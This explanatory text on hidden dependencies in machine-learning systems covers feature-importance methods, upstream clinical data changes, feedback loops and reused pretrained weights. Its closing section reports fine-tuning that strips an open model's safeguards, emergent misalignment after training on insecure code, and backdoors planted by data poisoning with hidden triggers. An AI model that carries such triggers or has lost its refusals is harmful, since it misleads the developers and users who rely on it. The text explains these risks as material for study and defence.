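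Confusing the two measures can hide a dependency completely. Suppose again that the order record appears in two identical columns, one from the ward and one from the billing system. Deleting the billing column and retraining leaves the error unchanged, so the column scores zero, and a team that ranked its dependencies by retraining would put it last. But if the deployed model puts all its weight on that column, shuffling it raises the error by 0.816.

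Shuffling imitates only one kind of fault, in which patients receive each other's values. If the order feed instead froze at its average value, the error would rise by 20/49, half as much as with shuffling. Tests that break a running system on purpose can cover more kinds of fault.

### Impossible records

Shuffling one of two correlated features creates combinations that never occur. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who left high school before they were born. No training example resembles these records, so the model has to extrapolate, and its output may be close to arbitrary.

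This does not distort the figures in the table, because a linear model applies the same formula everywhere, but it can distort results for more flexible models. Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that depended on ten features with known weights, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. Linear regression ranked the features correctly. Random forests, which average many decision trees, and small neural networks ranked the two correlated features above three others with the same true weight, and often above a feature with a weight 20% larger.

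A smaller simulation shows why. The outcome depended on only one feature, and a second, irrelevant feature closely tracked it. The forest predicted well where there were data. For combinations with no data, where one feature was high and the other low, its trees averaged outcomes from both ends of the range, so its predictions also depended on the irrelevant feature. Shuffling a feature creates many records with such combinations. The same thing seems to happen with real data. In a forest that predicted hourly bicycle hires, temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant when the researchers retrained the forest with the temperature column shuffled.

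Hooker and Mentch conclude that people should stop using permutation importance on correlated features, but that goes too far when the goal is to map a model's dependencies. If a fault at a hospital attaches order records to the wrong patients, the model will receive impossible combinations of inputs, and its erratic response to them is part of the damage being measured. Hooker and Mentch's objection fully applies when the goal is to learn how the model treats ordinary patients or which features matter in the world.

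Borgonovo and colleagues keep the shuffled records realistic. One of their methods works as follows:

1. Convert every feature to a normal distribution by matching ranks.
2. Predict the feature of interest from all the others.
3. Shuffle only the prediction errors among the records and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the result back to the original scale.

The new records provably follow the same distribution as the real ones if a *Gaussian copula* describes the features, meaning that the features jointly follow a normal distribution after the conversion by rank.

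The restriction also changes what the score measures. In the hospital example, replacing the order record with realistic values raises the error by 8/21, or 0.381, which is exactly twice the retraining figure and less than half of the 0.816 from ordinary shuffling. A team that adopts realistic shuffling because it looks more rigorous is therefore measuring how much the input adds to the others, rather than how much the model relies on it.

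### Shuffling correlated features as a group

Another way to avoid impossible pairs is to permute correlated features together. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) defines a grouped version of permutation importance that does this. Each patient receives another patient's oxygen reading and order record as a pair, which preserves the relation between the two. Impossible combinations with features outside the group can still arise, so a group should contain the features that depend most on one another.

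Measuring features as a group can give a very different result from measuring them separately. Shuffling the hospital's two features together raises the error by 1.714, whereas the increases from shuffling each one separately add up to only 1.061. The proportional difference is larger when the model is retrained without the features. Removing both raises the error by 0.857, about three and a half times the sum of the separate increases, 0.248, because a model retrained without one feature can use the other in its place. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, warn that each feature in an important group can look unimportant by itself, and that automatic feature selection may then discard them.

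A group of features can also score lower than any of its members alone. Bosschieter and colleagues found this in additive models, which sum one curve per feature, when two closely correlated features pushed the prediction in opposite directions. They scored each group by the average absolute value of the sum of its curves. They suggest age and medication as a medical example, since age raises the risk, medication lowers it, and older patients tend to take more of it. A low group score of this kind doesn't rule out a dependency, because the two effects cancel only while both inputs work. If the medication feed fails, the full effect of age remains.

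For the hypothetical hospital, it would make sense to group some inputs by supplier, regardless of how strongly they correlate. All the results from the outside laboratory arrive through one interface, so they are likely to fail together. Shuffling them as a group gives a rough estimate of how much the model's performance would drop if they did.

### Shapley values under correlation

Permutation gives one score for a whole set of patients. To explain the prediction for a single patient, many tools use *Shapley values*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to share the gains of a cooperative game among its players. The features are the players. They join one at a time, and each receives credit for the change in the expected prediction when it joins. Since the credit depends on who has joined already, the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

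φ*ᵢ* = average over all orders of [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

*S* is the set of features added before feature *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the expected prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The values for a patient add up to that patient's prediction minus the average prediction.

The definition leaves open what to assume about the unknown features. The *marginal* version, also called interventional, fills in their values from patients chosen at random. The *conditional* version, also called observational, uses patients who match this one on the known features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when all the features are independent.

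The model that lasso selection produced in the previous section shows the difference. It predicts severity as 0.8 times the order record and ignores the oxygen reading. Assume that all the quantities are normally distributed. For a patient whose oxygen reading and order record are both 1, where 0 is average, the model predicts a severity of 0.8.

| Version | Credit to oxygen | Credit to order record |
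|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0.80 |
| Conditional | 0.27 | 0.53 |

The conditional version gives the oxygen reading a third of the credit although the model never uses it. If only the oxygen reading is known, the best guess for the order record is 2/3, which gives an expected prediction of 0.53. If the order record is added first, adding the oxygen reading doesn't change the prediction. The oxygen reading's credit is the average of 0.53 and 0, or 0.27.

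*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that marginal and conditional values are each right for a different purpose. Marginal values give no credit to a feature that the model ignores, which makes them true to the model. Conditional values are true to the data because they spread the credit over all the features that carry the same information.

Two experiments illustrate the difference between marginal and conditional values. In the first, a model was trained to predict loan defaults, and each applicant's most influential features were then reset to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when the features were chosen by marginal rather than conditional values. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is how much the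 prediction changes when the feature is reset. In the second experiment, a lasso model was trained to predict a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Using conditional values identified more of the 40 than using marginal values, because lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated set and drop the rest, including some that affect the response.

An auditor could also use conditional values to check whether a model indirectly uses a sensitive feature that its builders left out. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict five-year mortality using survey data from 25,535 people, without giving it body mass index. Conditional values still assigned importance to body mass index, because waist size and other features were correlated with it.

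The marginal version is the right choice for finding out what happens when a feed breaks. The conditional values above would suggest that the hospital's model partly depends on the bedside monitors, even though nurses could unplug every monitor without changing any predictions. Like permutation, the marginal version has the weakness of running the model on impossible records. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used tools such as TreeSHAP use the marginal version by default, which can inflate the apparent importance of correlated features. The default output describes the model, so an analyst who reads it as a finding about patients can easily draw the wrong conclusion.

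The version is only one of many choices to make. In a comparison cited in Sarpong and Commey's survey, Krishna and colleagues tested six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every such method rests on assumptions, and they offer a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Readers cannot interpret a list of "top features" without knowing at least the version and the comparison group.

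### Comparing sites with the Normalised Sensitivity Ratio

All of these measures describe how much a model uses a feature. None of them can tell whether the feature's link with the outcome will last. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *From Training to Deployment*, try to answer that question for a model that is already trained, using data from several sites. Their Normalised Sensitivity Ratio takes one feature at a time:

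1. Choose one hospital as the reference. At another hospital, replace each patient's value of the feature with a random value from the reference hospital, and leave the other features alone.
2. Run the model on the original and altered records, and average the absolute change in its output.
3. Repeat this for every other hospital, which gives one average per hospital.
4. Divide the variance of these averages by the square of their mean. This is the squared *coefficient of variation*, a measure of relative spread.

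If the ratio is near zero, swapping the feature has the same effect everywhere, and the method classifies the feature as causal. If the ratio is clearly positive, the method classifies the feature as spurious.

Suppose the order record averages 0 at the reference hospital and 1 and 2 at two others, where doctors order more tests. With the two-feature model and normal distributions, the average change in output is 0.86 at one hospital and 1.23 at the other, giving a ratio of 0.063. If the oxygen readings have the same distribution everywhere, the average change is 0.39 at both hospitals and the ratio is zero. (Low oxygen is an effect of the illness, not a cause, but it is the stable signal.) The feature's weight cancels out in the division, so the method can detect a spurious feature that the model uses only slightly. For the same reason, the ratio does not measure how much harm the feature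 could do, and a team would still need permutation importance for that.

#### Conditions and failures

The method needs at least three sites, including the reference, because a single average has no variance. The other sites must also be at unequal distances from the reference. If the order record averaged 1 at one hospital and −1 at the other, the change in output would be 0.86 at both, so the ratio would be zero. The method also works poorly when sites differ only slightly, because the ratio shrinks with the fourth power of the shift.

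The hardest condition to meet is that the causal features have the same distribution at every site. If one hospital admits sicker patients, its oxygen readings will differ from those at the reference hospital, and the method may classify a valid signal as spurious. Vlontzos and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but it is severe because they offer multi-site clinical data as a main application, and hospitals commonly differ in the patients they treat.

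The method can also err in the other direction by classifying a non-causal feature as causal. The calculation never uses the patients' outcomes, and for a linear model the ratio depends only on how the feature's values are distributed at each site. When the invented hospital began to order tests on a rota, the order record lost its link with severity but kept its mean and variance. If other hospitals had adopted the same rota, the ratio for the order record would be zero, and the method would classify it as causal.

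#### The bicycle test

The method separated causal from spurious features perfectly on artificial data that met the conditions, with five or more sites and large enough shifts. The main test on real data used bicycle-hire records, which the team divided into five periods to serve as sites. They labelled eight of the twelve features, such as temperature and hour of the day, as causal and the other four as proxies or trends.

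Vlontzos and colleagues report that the method recovered six of the eight causal features, with a "Precision@7" of 0.75. These figures are inconsistent, because precision at seven is the share of the seven top-ranked features that are causal, so six causal features would give 6/7, or 0.86. The reported 0.75 equals 6/8, the share of the causal features that the method found. Their results table, which averages four kinds of shift, also gives an F-measure of 0.70. That is consistent with a precision of 0.75, but it implies about 5.25 causal features in the top seven, not six.

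Seven features picked at random would include 4.67 causal ones on average, a precision of 0.67, so the method did only a little better than chance. Its 17-point lead over lasso is also less impressive than it seems, because lasso's precision of 0.58 was below chance. On a second dataset, about wine, the best precision was 0.57, compared with 0.55 for random picks.

The test has other problems. Average temperature, one of the features labelled causal, differed between the periods by 6 to 9 °C, which violates the method's central condition. The team also report that a significance test classified 10 of the 12 features correctly with 4 false negatives, which is arithmetically impossible. Comparing a model's sensitivity across sites is a good idea, but so far there is little reason to trust the ratio outside simulations.

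### Explanations that follow what stands out

For images, attribution methods produce a map of the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the model's output. Researchers have used these maps to identify models that rely on shortcuts, such as one that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether the maps reveal what a model has learned.

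In one experiment, researchers trained neural networks to tell 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs, using three versions of the pictures. In the *confounded* version, a translucent watermark covered part of 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, which made it a useful clue. In the *balanced* version, half of each kind had the watermark, so it was no help. The third version had no watermarks. The networks trained on confounded pictures used the watermark. Their AUROC, a measure of how well a model separates two classes, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, was 92 on similar test pictures but 79 on test pictures where the watermark no longer went with dogs. The networks trained on balanced pictures scored 89 on both sets.

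Despite this difference, the watermark was hardly more prominent in the attribution maps of the confounded networks than in those of the other networks. All five attribution methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance whenever a watermark was present, however the network had been trained. The presence of a watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, and its usefulness as a clue in training accounted for 2% to 3%. The maps also looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model.

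The team concluded that the maps mainly follow *salience*, or how much something stands out through brightness or sharp edges. They tested this by training networks on the same pictures with the number scale reversed, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The networks were as accurate as before, but two of the five methods now gave the bright watermark less importance than the same area without it, and a third did so in two of the three versions. A second experiment, which altered the brightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles, gave similar results for four of the five methods.

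Networks trained without watermarks lost up to five points of accuracy when watermarks appeared, so a map may be correct to highlight a watermark even if the network never saw one in training. But this doesn't explain why the maps for the confounded and balanced networks were so similar. Testing accuracy on pictures in which the watermark was no longer associated with dogs did expose the shortcut. The study covers image classifiers and uses the methods' default settings, so its percentages do not apply to tables of laboratory results.

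An audit can also go wrong by relying on correlations in the auditor's own data. Janizek and colleagues trained multimodal models on simple shapes and colours, and reversed the link between one spurious feature and the label in the audit images. An audit based only on correlations between visual features and the model's answers got the direction of that feature's effect right 18% of the time. Their method, which uses the model's internal calculations, was right 92% of the time. A hospital that audits a model with its own X-rays could make the same mistake as the correlation-based audit if a marker in the corner of its images is correlated with pneumonia. In another test, the internal method failed on features that concerned position within the image.

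Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed eight versions of Shapley values to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who judged whether cases were risky. Across 3,735 case reviews, none of the versions made reviewers more accurate than having no explanation, but explanations consistently made them more confident. The usual technical metrics for explanations, such as how few features they highlight, poorly predicted whether reviewers found them clear. The reviewers mostly handled financial cases, and clinicians may respond differently. Still, a chart of top features on the hospital's warning screen could make the night team more confident in a score without helping them spot a wrong one.

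## Upstream data that changes without notice

A hospital can know exactly how heavily its model relies on a laboratory feed and still not hear when the laboratory recalibrates an analyser. Sculley and colleagues describe several types of dependency that lead to surprises like this. These include unstable inputs, underused inputs, other systems that reuse the model's predictions, and predictions that alter the data a model later learns from.

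### Unstable inputs

An input is unstable if its behaviour changes over time. It may come from another model that its owners retrain, or from a lookup table that someone recalculates as new data arrive. It may also belong to another team, which can change it at any time. Even improving an input can make a model less accurate, because a model trained on a miscalibrated input has probably adjusted to the error, and a silent correction will cause errors in predictions that used to be right.

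Suppose a blood test at the invented hospital reads 10% high, and patients are in danger when their true value is above 100. In the old records these patients have readings above 110, so the model has learned to alert above 110. When the laboratory corrects the fault, the model still alerts only above 110 and misses patients whose values are between 100 and 110.

| True value | Old reading | Alert? | Corrected reading | Alert? |
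|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 104.5 | No | 95 | No |
| 105 | 115.5 | Yes | 105 | No |
| 115 | 126.5 | Yes | 115 | Yes |

Once the data becomes more accurate, patients whose true values lie between 100 and 110 no longer trigger an alert. If true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 20, the share of patients with an alert drops from 15.9% to 6.7%.

Retraining helps slowly, because right after the correction most of the training records still use the old scale. If the model can use only one threshold and both kinds of mistake count equally, the old threshold of 110 still gives the fewest errors until about 59% of the records come from the corrected feed. A team that retrains every month on the past year's data would keep the wrong threshold for about seven months.

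*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina et al., 2025) describes such a change at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation. Clalit uses a model with 48 features to predict which chronically ill patients will need hospital care within a year, so that nurses can contact them first. In March 2023, its laboratories switched to a new kit for measuring lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that rises with tissue damage. Clalit's monitoring system detected the shift in mid-2023. The model uses each patient's latest result, so patients probably moved to the new scale one by one at their next test, which would explain why the distribution of results kept drifting for 18 months.

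The damage would have been slight. After 18 months in a simulation without any correction, absolute risk had shifted by more than 0.1% for nearly 10% of patients and by more than 1% for about 1%. Noori and colleagues note that a more important feature could have caused more damage.

### Underused inputs

Some inputs add almost nothing to a model's accuracy but can still break it. Sculley and colleagues imagine a shop that replaces its product numbers and, to ease the transition, keeps both the old and new numbers as features. New products get only a new number, but the model still uses the old numbers for some older products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the predictions for those products go wrong.

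Inputs like this accumulate in ordinary ways. A newer feature makes an older one redundant and nobody notices, or a team under deadline pressure adds a bundle of features because the bundle helped overall. Researchers keep features that bring only tiny gains. Sometimes two features are strongly correlated and the model relies on the less directly causal one, as with the order record.

Sculley and colleagues recommend regular leave-one-feature-out tests to find inputs that a team can remove. As with the duplicated order record, removing either the old or the new product number alone might barely change the model's performance, so the team should not delete both at once. The team also has to deploy the retrained model before the supplier switches off the old column.

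### Outputs that other systems reuse

Predictions often end up in files or logs that other teams can read. Sculley and colleagues use the term *undeclared consumers* for systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners. At the invented hospital, the bed managers might use the hourly risk scores to plan how many intensive-care beds to keep free. If the model's owners then rescaled the scores, they would disrupt this planning without knowing it.

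The US Veterans Health Administration's Care Assessment Needs score ranks more than five million veterans by their risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. Several of the agency's offices also use the score in a quality measure, the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative-care visit. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) found that 18.3% of the veterans flagged in 2016 were hospitalised or died within 90 days, compared with 14.3% of those flagged in 2020. They estimate that this added 18,288 false positives. The quality measure therefore covered a group in which a smaller share of veterans were really at high risk.

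Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the inputs whose distributions had shifted most, but this did not help. Their figures suggest this is because almost all of the decline in the share of correct flags came from the change in case mix and outcomes, and very little from worse ranking. The score always flags the top tenth of veterans, and it caught about 48% of the hospitalisations and deaths in both years. But the share of veterans who were hospitalised or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, mostly around the start of the pandemic. That drop alone would lower the share of correct flags to about 14.4%.

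Teams can also reuse a model on purpose. A *correction cascade* starts when a team needs a model for a slightly different problem and trains a small correction on top of an existing one. Suppose the invented hospital's model overestimates risk in pregnant patients by 0.10, and the maternity unit adds a correction that subtracts 0.10. If the model's developers later fix the overestimate, the maternity scores become 0.10 too low. When several corrections are stacked, improving any one model can harm the system, which Sculley and colleagues call an *improvement deadlock*. They suggest either adding features to the original model so that it can distinguish the cases or building a separate model.

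### Improvements that make a system worse

Retraining everything downstream does not always resolve such a deadlock. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied systems in which some models use the outputs of others. They call an update *self-defeating* if it improves an upstream model but worsens a downstream one even after the downstream model is retrained. They assume that teams train the models separately, since some may belong to cloud providers and others may use incompatible software.

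Their analysis compares the trained downstream model with the best possible predictor for its task, and splits the gap into three parts:

- **Upstream error** is the loss that remains even with the best possible downstream model, because the upstream output lacks something the task needs. It can grow if the two models have different goals. A better cat-and-dog classifier might represent all dogs alike, which makes it less useful for telling breeds apart.
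- **Downstream approximation error** is the extra loss from restricting the downstream model to a certain family, such as linear models. More accurate upstream outputs can form a pattern that a linear model cannot follow.
- **Downstream estimation error** is the extra loss from training on limited data with an imperfect procedure. The new outputs may require more examples than the team has.

When a downstream model uses two upstream models, the error of their combined estimate depends on how correlated their errors are, as well as on how accurate each model is. Suppose two models estimate the severity of a patient's illness, which has variance 1, with independent errors of variance 1 and 0.5. The best combination has a mean squared error of 1/(1 + 1 + 2) = 0.25. A new version of the weaker model then halves its error variance to 0.5, but now makes exactly the same errors as the other model.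 The second estimate adds no information, so the mean squared error rises to 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33. Improving one upstream model has made the system worse, even if the downstream model is retrained perfectly.

#### The driving experiment

Wu and colleagues tested a system that a self-driving car might use. One model estimates *disparity*, the shift in an object's position between the images from two cameras, which indicates how far away the object is. Other models use these estimates to detect cars and pedestrians in three dimensions. Changing the disparity model's training objective reduced its average error from 1.28 to 1.21. The team then retrained two types of detector on its output. The table gives the detectors' average precision, where higher is better.

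| Task and detector | Old disparity model | New disparity model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN trained only on nearby people | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet trained only on nearby people | 44.10 | 46.14 |

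Car detection probably got worse because the upstream error was higher. The new disparity model's objective favoured accuracy at short range over long range, and most cars are far away. The pedestrian test covered only people within 20 metres, where the new model should have helped, but the detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes were now noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained the detectors only on nearby people, the new model gave better results than the old one.

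This remedy only returned Point-RCNN to about its original score (34.20, compared with 34.42), but it raised Frustum PointNet from 43.02 to 46.14. The losses in car detection are only about one point, and with a single figure for each combination, it is hard to rule out chance differences between training runs. The drop of almost seven points for pedestrians is more convincing. The team judged the disparity model by the same measure it had used to train the new version, while the old version had been trained to minimise errors in distance, so "improved" here means improved on that one measure.

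### Feedback loops

A model can also change the data that it or another model will learn from. Sculley and colleagues call this feedback loop *direct* when a model influences the selection of its own training data, and *hidden* when two systems affect each other through the outside world. For example, one part of a web page may choose products while another chooses reviews, and a change in either alters what people click on. The systems may belong to different companies, such as two investment firms whose models trade in the same market.

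A useful hospital model can create a feedback loop, because the care it prompts changes the records used to retrain it. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain pattern of results deteriorate without extra care, and 20% deteriorate with it. A predicted risk above 30% triggers an alert. The first model predicts 40%, so the patients receive extra care and 20% of them deteriorate. A model retrained on those records predicts 20%, which triggers no alert. The extra care stops, and the deterioration rate returns to 40%.

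A simulation with intensive-care data points to the same problem. Models predicting kidney injury and death could impair both their own performance and that of other models, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). OR Manager (2023) reports that the researchers looked at retraining a model after use, building a new model after another was already in use, and running two models at once. Retraining could make performance worse because the model's earlier use had disrupted the relation between patients' symptoms and their outcomes.

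Alerts can affect a model's inputs as well as the outcomes it predicts. Noori and colleagues studied BEACON, an early-warning model in an intensive-care unit in Bern, over 212 admissions. Laboratory testing increased after alerts. BEACON's predicted risk also fell as a patient's last laboratory result grew older, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. If the two effects combine, patients with alerts get new tests, which keep their predicted risk from falling with the age of their results, while the predicted risk of patients without alerts declines.

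Using randomisation or keeping some data free from the model's influence can weaken a direct feedback loop. In a hospital, either could mean withholding alerts from some patients, which is hard to justify once doctors believe the alerts work.

### Clinical models after a change in records or practice

The clearest measurements of a sudden change come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which replaced its intensive-care record system in 2008. The new system gave every measurement a new code, so heart rate, for example, went from 211 to 220045. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) trained models to predict deaths, using 21,877 stays from before and after the switch. They retrained the models every year on all earlier data, then tested them on the following year.

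The table shows the largest fall in AUROC from the first test year to any later one, with AUROC given out of 1 rather than 100. In the last column, the 181 raw codes were grouped into 68 concepts using clinicians' knowledge, so both heart-rate codes fed the same feature.

| Model | Largest fall, raw codes | Largest fall, grouped codes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
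| LSTM, a neural network for sequences | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D, a similar network that handles missing values | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Even with yearly retraining, most of the models that used raw codes did not recover quickly. GRU-D began to recover after about two years of new data. The usual way of testing, which shuffles all the years together, would have hidden much of the problem. Nestor and colleagues found that the random forest scored 0.82 on raw codes when tested this way, but averaged 0.76 over successive future years. These tests were retrospective, and in a working hospital somebody would probably have noticed that every old column was empty.

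Changes in staff behaviour are harder to see, and they can affect a model more than a new measuring method does. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) simulated deploying a model that predicts deaths at seven Toronto hospitals. Two hospitals had upgraded their test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, but this caused no detectable shift in the data. At another hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered BNP, a test for heart failure, and D-dimer, a test for blood clots. Those changes caused shifts, and the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease.

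In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical models for 18 to 24 months of live use, while nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds. One of them predicted which ward patients would need intensive care within 24 hours, much like the model at the invented hospital. Its AUROC was 0.82 in validation, 0.81 in the first six months of use and 0.78 after that. Its *calibration slope* fell much sooner, from 1.01 to 0.88 and then 0.71. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means the predicted risks are too extreme. The model still ranked patients fairly well, but its probabilities had become misleading, which matters when a fixed threshold triggers an alert.

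For this model, the decline in calibration tracked missing and late inputs, including recent vital signs and pending laboratory results, much more closely than changes in patient demographics. This suggests, but does not prove, that the flow of data was at fault. If staff acted on high scores and kept those patients out of intensive care, the predictions would also look too high, even if every input arrived on time.

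Models sometimes keep working after such changes. Kim, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results*, ran a model at Stanford that predicts whether a genetic test for blood cancers will find a mutation. During the study, an update to the record system changed the names of medications, and the test was expanded to cover more genes. The model's AUROC was 0.77 in live use and 0.76 on older data. The live figure has a confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.87, so a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed.

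### Preventive practices and their costs

#### Versioned copies

A team can keep a frozen copy of an input and switch to a newer version only after testing it. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a table that assigns words to topics. The copy gradually goes stale, and somebody has to maintain several versions of the same input. This works only for things a team can copy, such as tables, code and upstream models, and not for a live blood test. If the laboratory announces its correction, however, the hypothetical hospital can multiply the new readings by 1.1 to restore the old scale until it has a retrained model.

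*Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends locking the model version for each clinical release and recording its data snapshot and software dependencies. If anyone later changes how an input reaches the model, the team should reassess the model's performance.

The grouped codes in the Boston study protect a model in a similar way, by placing a stable layer between it and the record system. Clinicians have to build that layer by hand for each database. The layer can also hide changes. The Boston grouping combined glucose values from finger-prick, serum and whole-blood tests, so a hospital that switched from one method to another would see no change in the column.

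#### Schema and range checks

A *schema* lists the columns a dataset should contain and the type of value in each. Automatic checks against it are easy to run, and they would have caught the empty heart-rate column in Boston at once. They would miss the corrected blood test, because 105 and 115.5 are both plausible results. Drift alarms, which compare distributions over time, can catch some of these changes in meaning. Narrowing the permitted range is risky in a hospital, since the most extreme values often belong to the sickest patients.

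Part of the problem is that systems store values as bare numbers, which Sculley and colleagues regard as a warning sign in a system's design. If each result carried its unit, analyser and calibration version, software could compare these details with those in the training data. The laboratory would have to supply them with every result.

#### Data contracts and named owners

In a *data contract*, the supplier and user of a dataset agree on what each field means, how quickly the data will arrive and how much notice the supplier will give before changing it. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* points out that teams can plan for technical or clinical changes they know about in advance. But a laboratory with hundreds of clients may not want to negotiate with each of them, and may consider correcting a 10% error routine maintenance that needs no announcement. A useful contract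 would therefore list specific events that require notice, such as the changes in analysers, methods, reference intervals and reporting formats that *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* identifies as possible threats to earlier validation.

Someone also has to read the notice that upstream data has changed. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* found through interviews that most institutions monitored their models by ad hoc methods. One clinical informatician recalled that about five years earlier, "we weren't monitoring anything." Naming an owner for each input takes staff time, and the hospital has to name a new one when that person leaves.

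#### Access control and lineage

Restricting access to a model's outputs forces other teams to register before they use them. Sculley and colleagues observe that without such barriers, engineers with a deadline will take whatever signal is most convenient. But restrictions also slow down people with good reasons to use the outputs, and some may copy them by hand instead, which would be even harder to trace.

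Automatic lineage tracing is most useful before a deletion. An engineer who wants to remove the old product numbers can look up every model that still reads them. But tracing would not reveal the laboratory's correction, because the correction doesn't change any connections.

Noori and colleagues propose a finer record called MedLog, which stores the model version, inputs and output of every prediction, and the patient's outcome when known. They estimate this would take gigabytes to terabytes of storage per hospital per day, and the logs would need encryption because they contain confidential patient data. The invented hospital could use such a log to find every patient who lost an alert after the laboratory's correction, but only once somebody had noticed that the readings had changed.

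## Pretrained weights and training data made by others

Freezing a copy of an upstream model protects a system from later changes to that model, but also preserves any fault already in the copy. The invented hospital uses a frozen copy of a small model to process the summaries of the nurses' notes. A stranger uploaded the model's pretrained weights, and nobody at the hospital has seen the training data.

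Many developers now build on pretrained weights and training data made by others. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected 2,942,466 public model records from Hugging Face, a widely used hub. Only 97,940 of the models, about 3%, had more than 100 downloads, so most reuse seems to start from a small share of the available models.

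### From download to redistribution

A developer can run downloaded weights unchanged, but usually adapts them. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller set of examples from the new task. *Merging* averages the weights of several models that started from the same original. *Distillation* trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". The developer can then upload the result under a new name, and others can build on it. The American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* reports that Alibaba's Qwen family has more than 113,000 derivatives on Hugging Face. These may share the mistakes of the original models.

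Fine-tuning moves the weights only part of the way from where they started. A common method called LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, leaves the old weights untouched. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe how it freezes each matrix of pretrained weights *W*₀ and learns a correction to add to it:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

*B* has *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows, where *r* is the *rank* of the correction and α scales its size. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8, the correction has 65,536 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million frozen ones. Merging two models by averaging their weights also keeps all of *W*₀ but halves each developer's changes, since the average of *W*₀ + Δ₁ and *W*₀ + Δ₂ is *W*₀ + (Δ₁ + Δ₂)/2.

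### What fine-tuning leaves in place

In a linear model without a penalty, each training step changes a weight in proportion to the prediction error times the value of that weight's input, so a weight whose input is zero in every fine-tuning example never changes. Suppose the hospital's downloaded model learned, from some quirk of its original data, to lower its risk score whenever a summary mentions dialysis. The hospital fine-tunes it on 2,000 summaries from a ward with no dialysis patients and tests it on 500 more from the same ward. The test results look good, but the dialysis weight is unchanged, and a dialysis patient on another ward gets a score that is too low. In a neural network, different inputs share weights, so fine-tuning may change the old behaviour by accident, but nothing in the new task specifically corrects it.

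A model can inherit social biases or weakened safeguards in the same way. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) warn that a few thousand dollars of computing can strip the safeguards from a powerful open model made by the Chinese company Zhipu. The model's refusal rate fell from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%, according to an account of the report in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A developer who fine-tunes a copy stripped this way to answer billing questions has no reason to test whether it still refuses dangerous requests.

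Fine-tuning data can also cause changes far outside its own subject. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) builds on work by Betley and colleagues, who found that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after they fine-tuned it on deliberately insecure code. A test of the model's coding alone would have missed the malicious answers.

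A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*, such as an unusual phrase. It is the hardest inherited fault to find, because the model behaves normally in every test that lacks the trigger.

### Poisoning with a few hundred documents

An attacker can plant a backdoor by *poisoning* the training data, or slipping in examples that link the trigger to the unwanted behaviour. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data. Large models train on so much text that supplying even a tiny percentage would be impractical.

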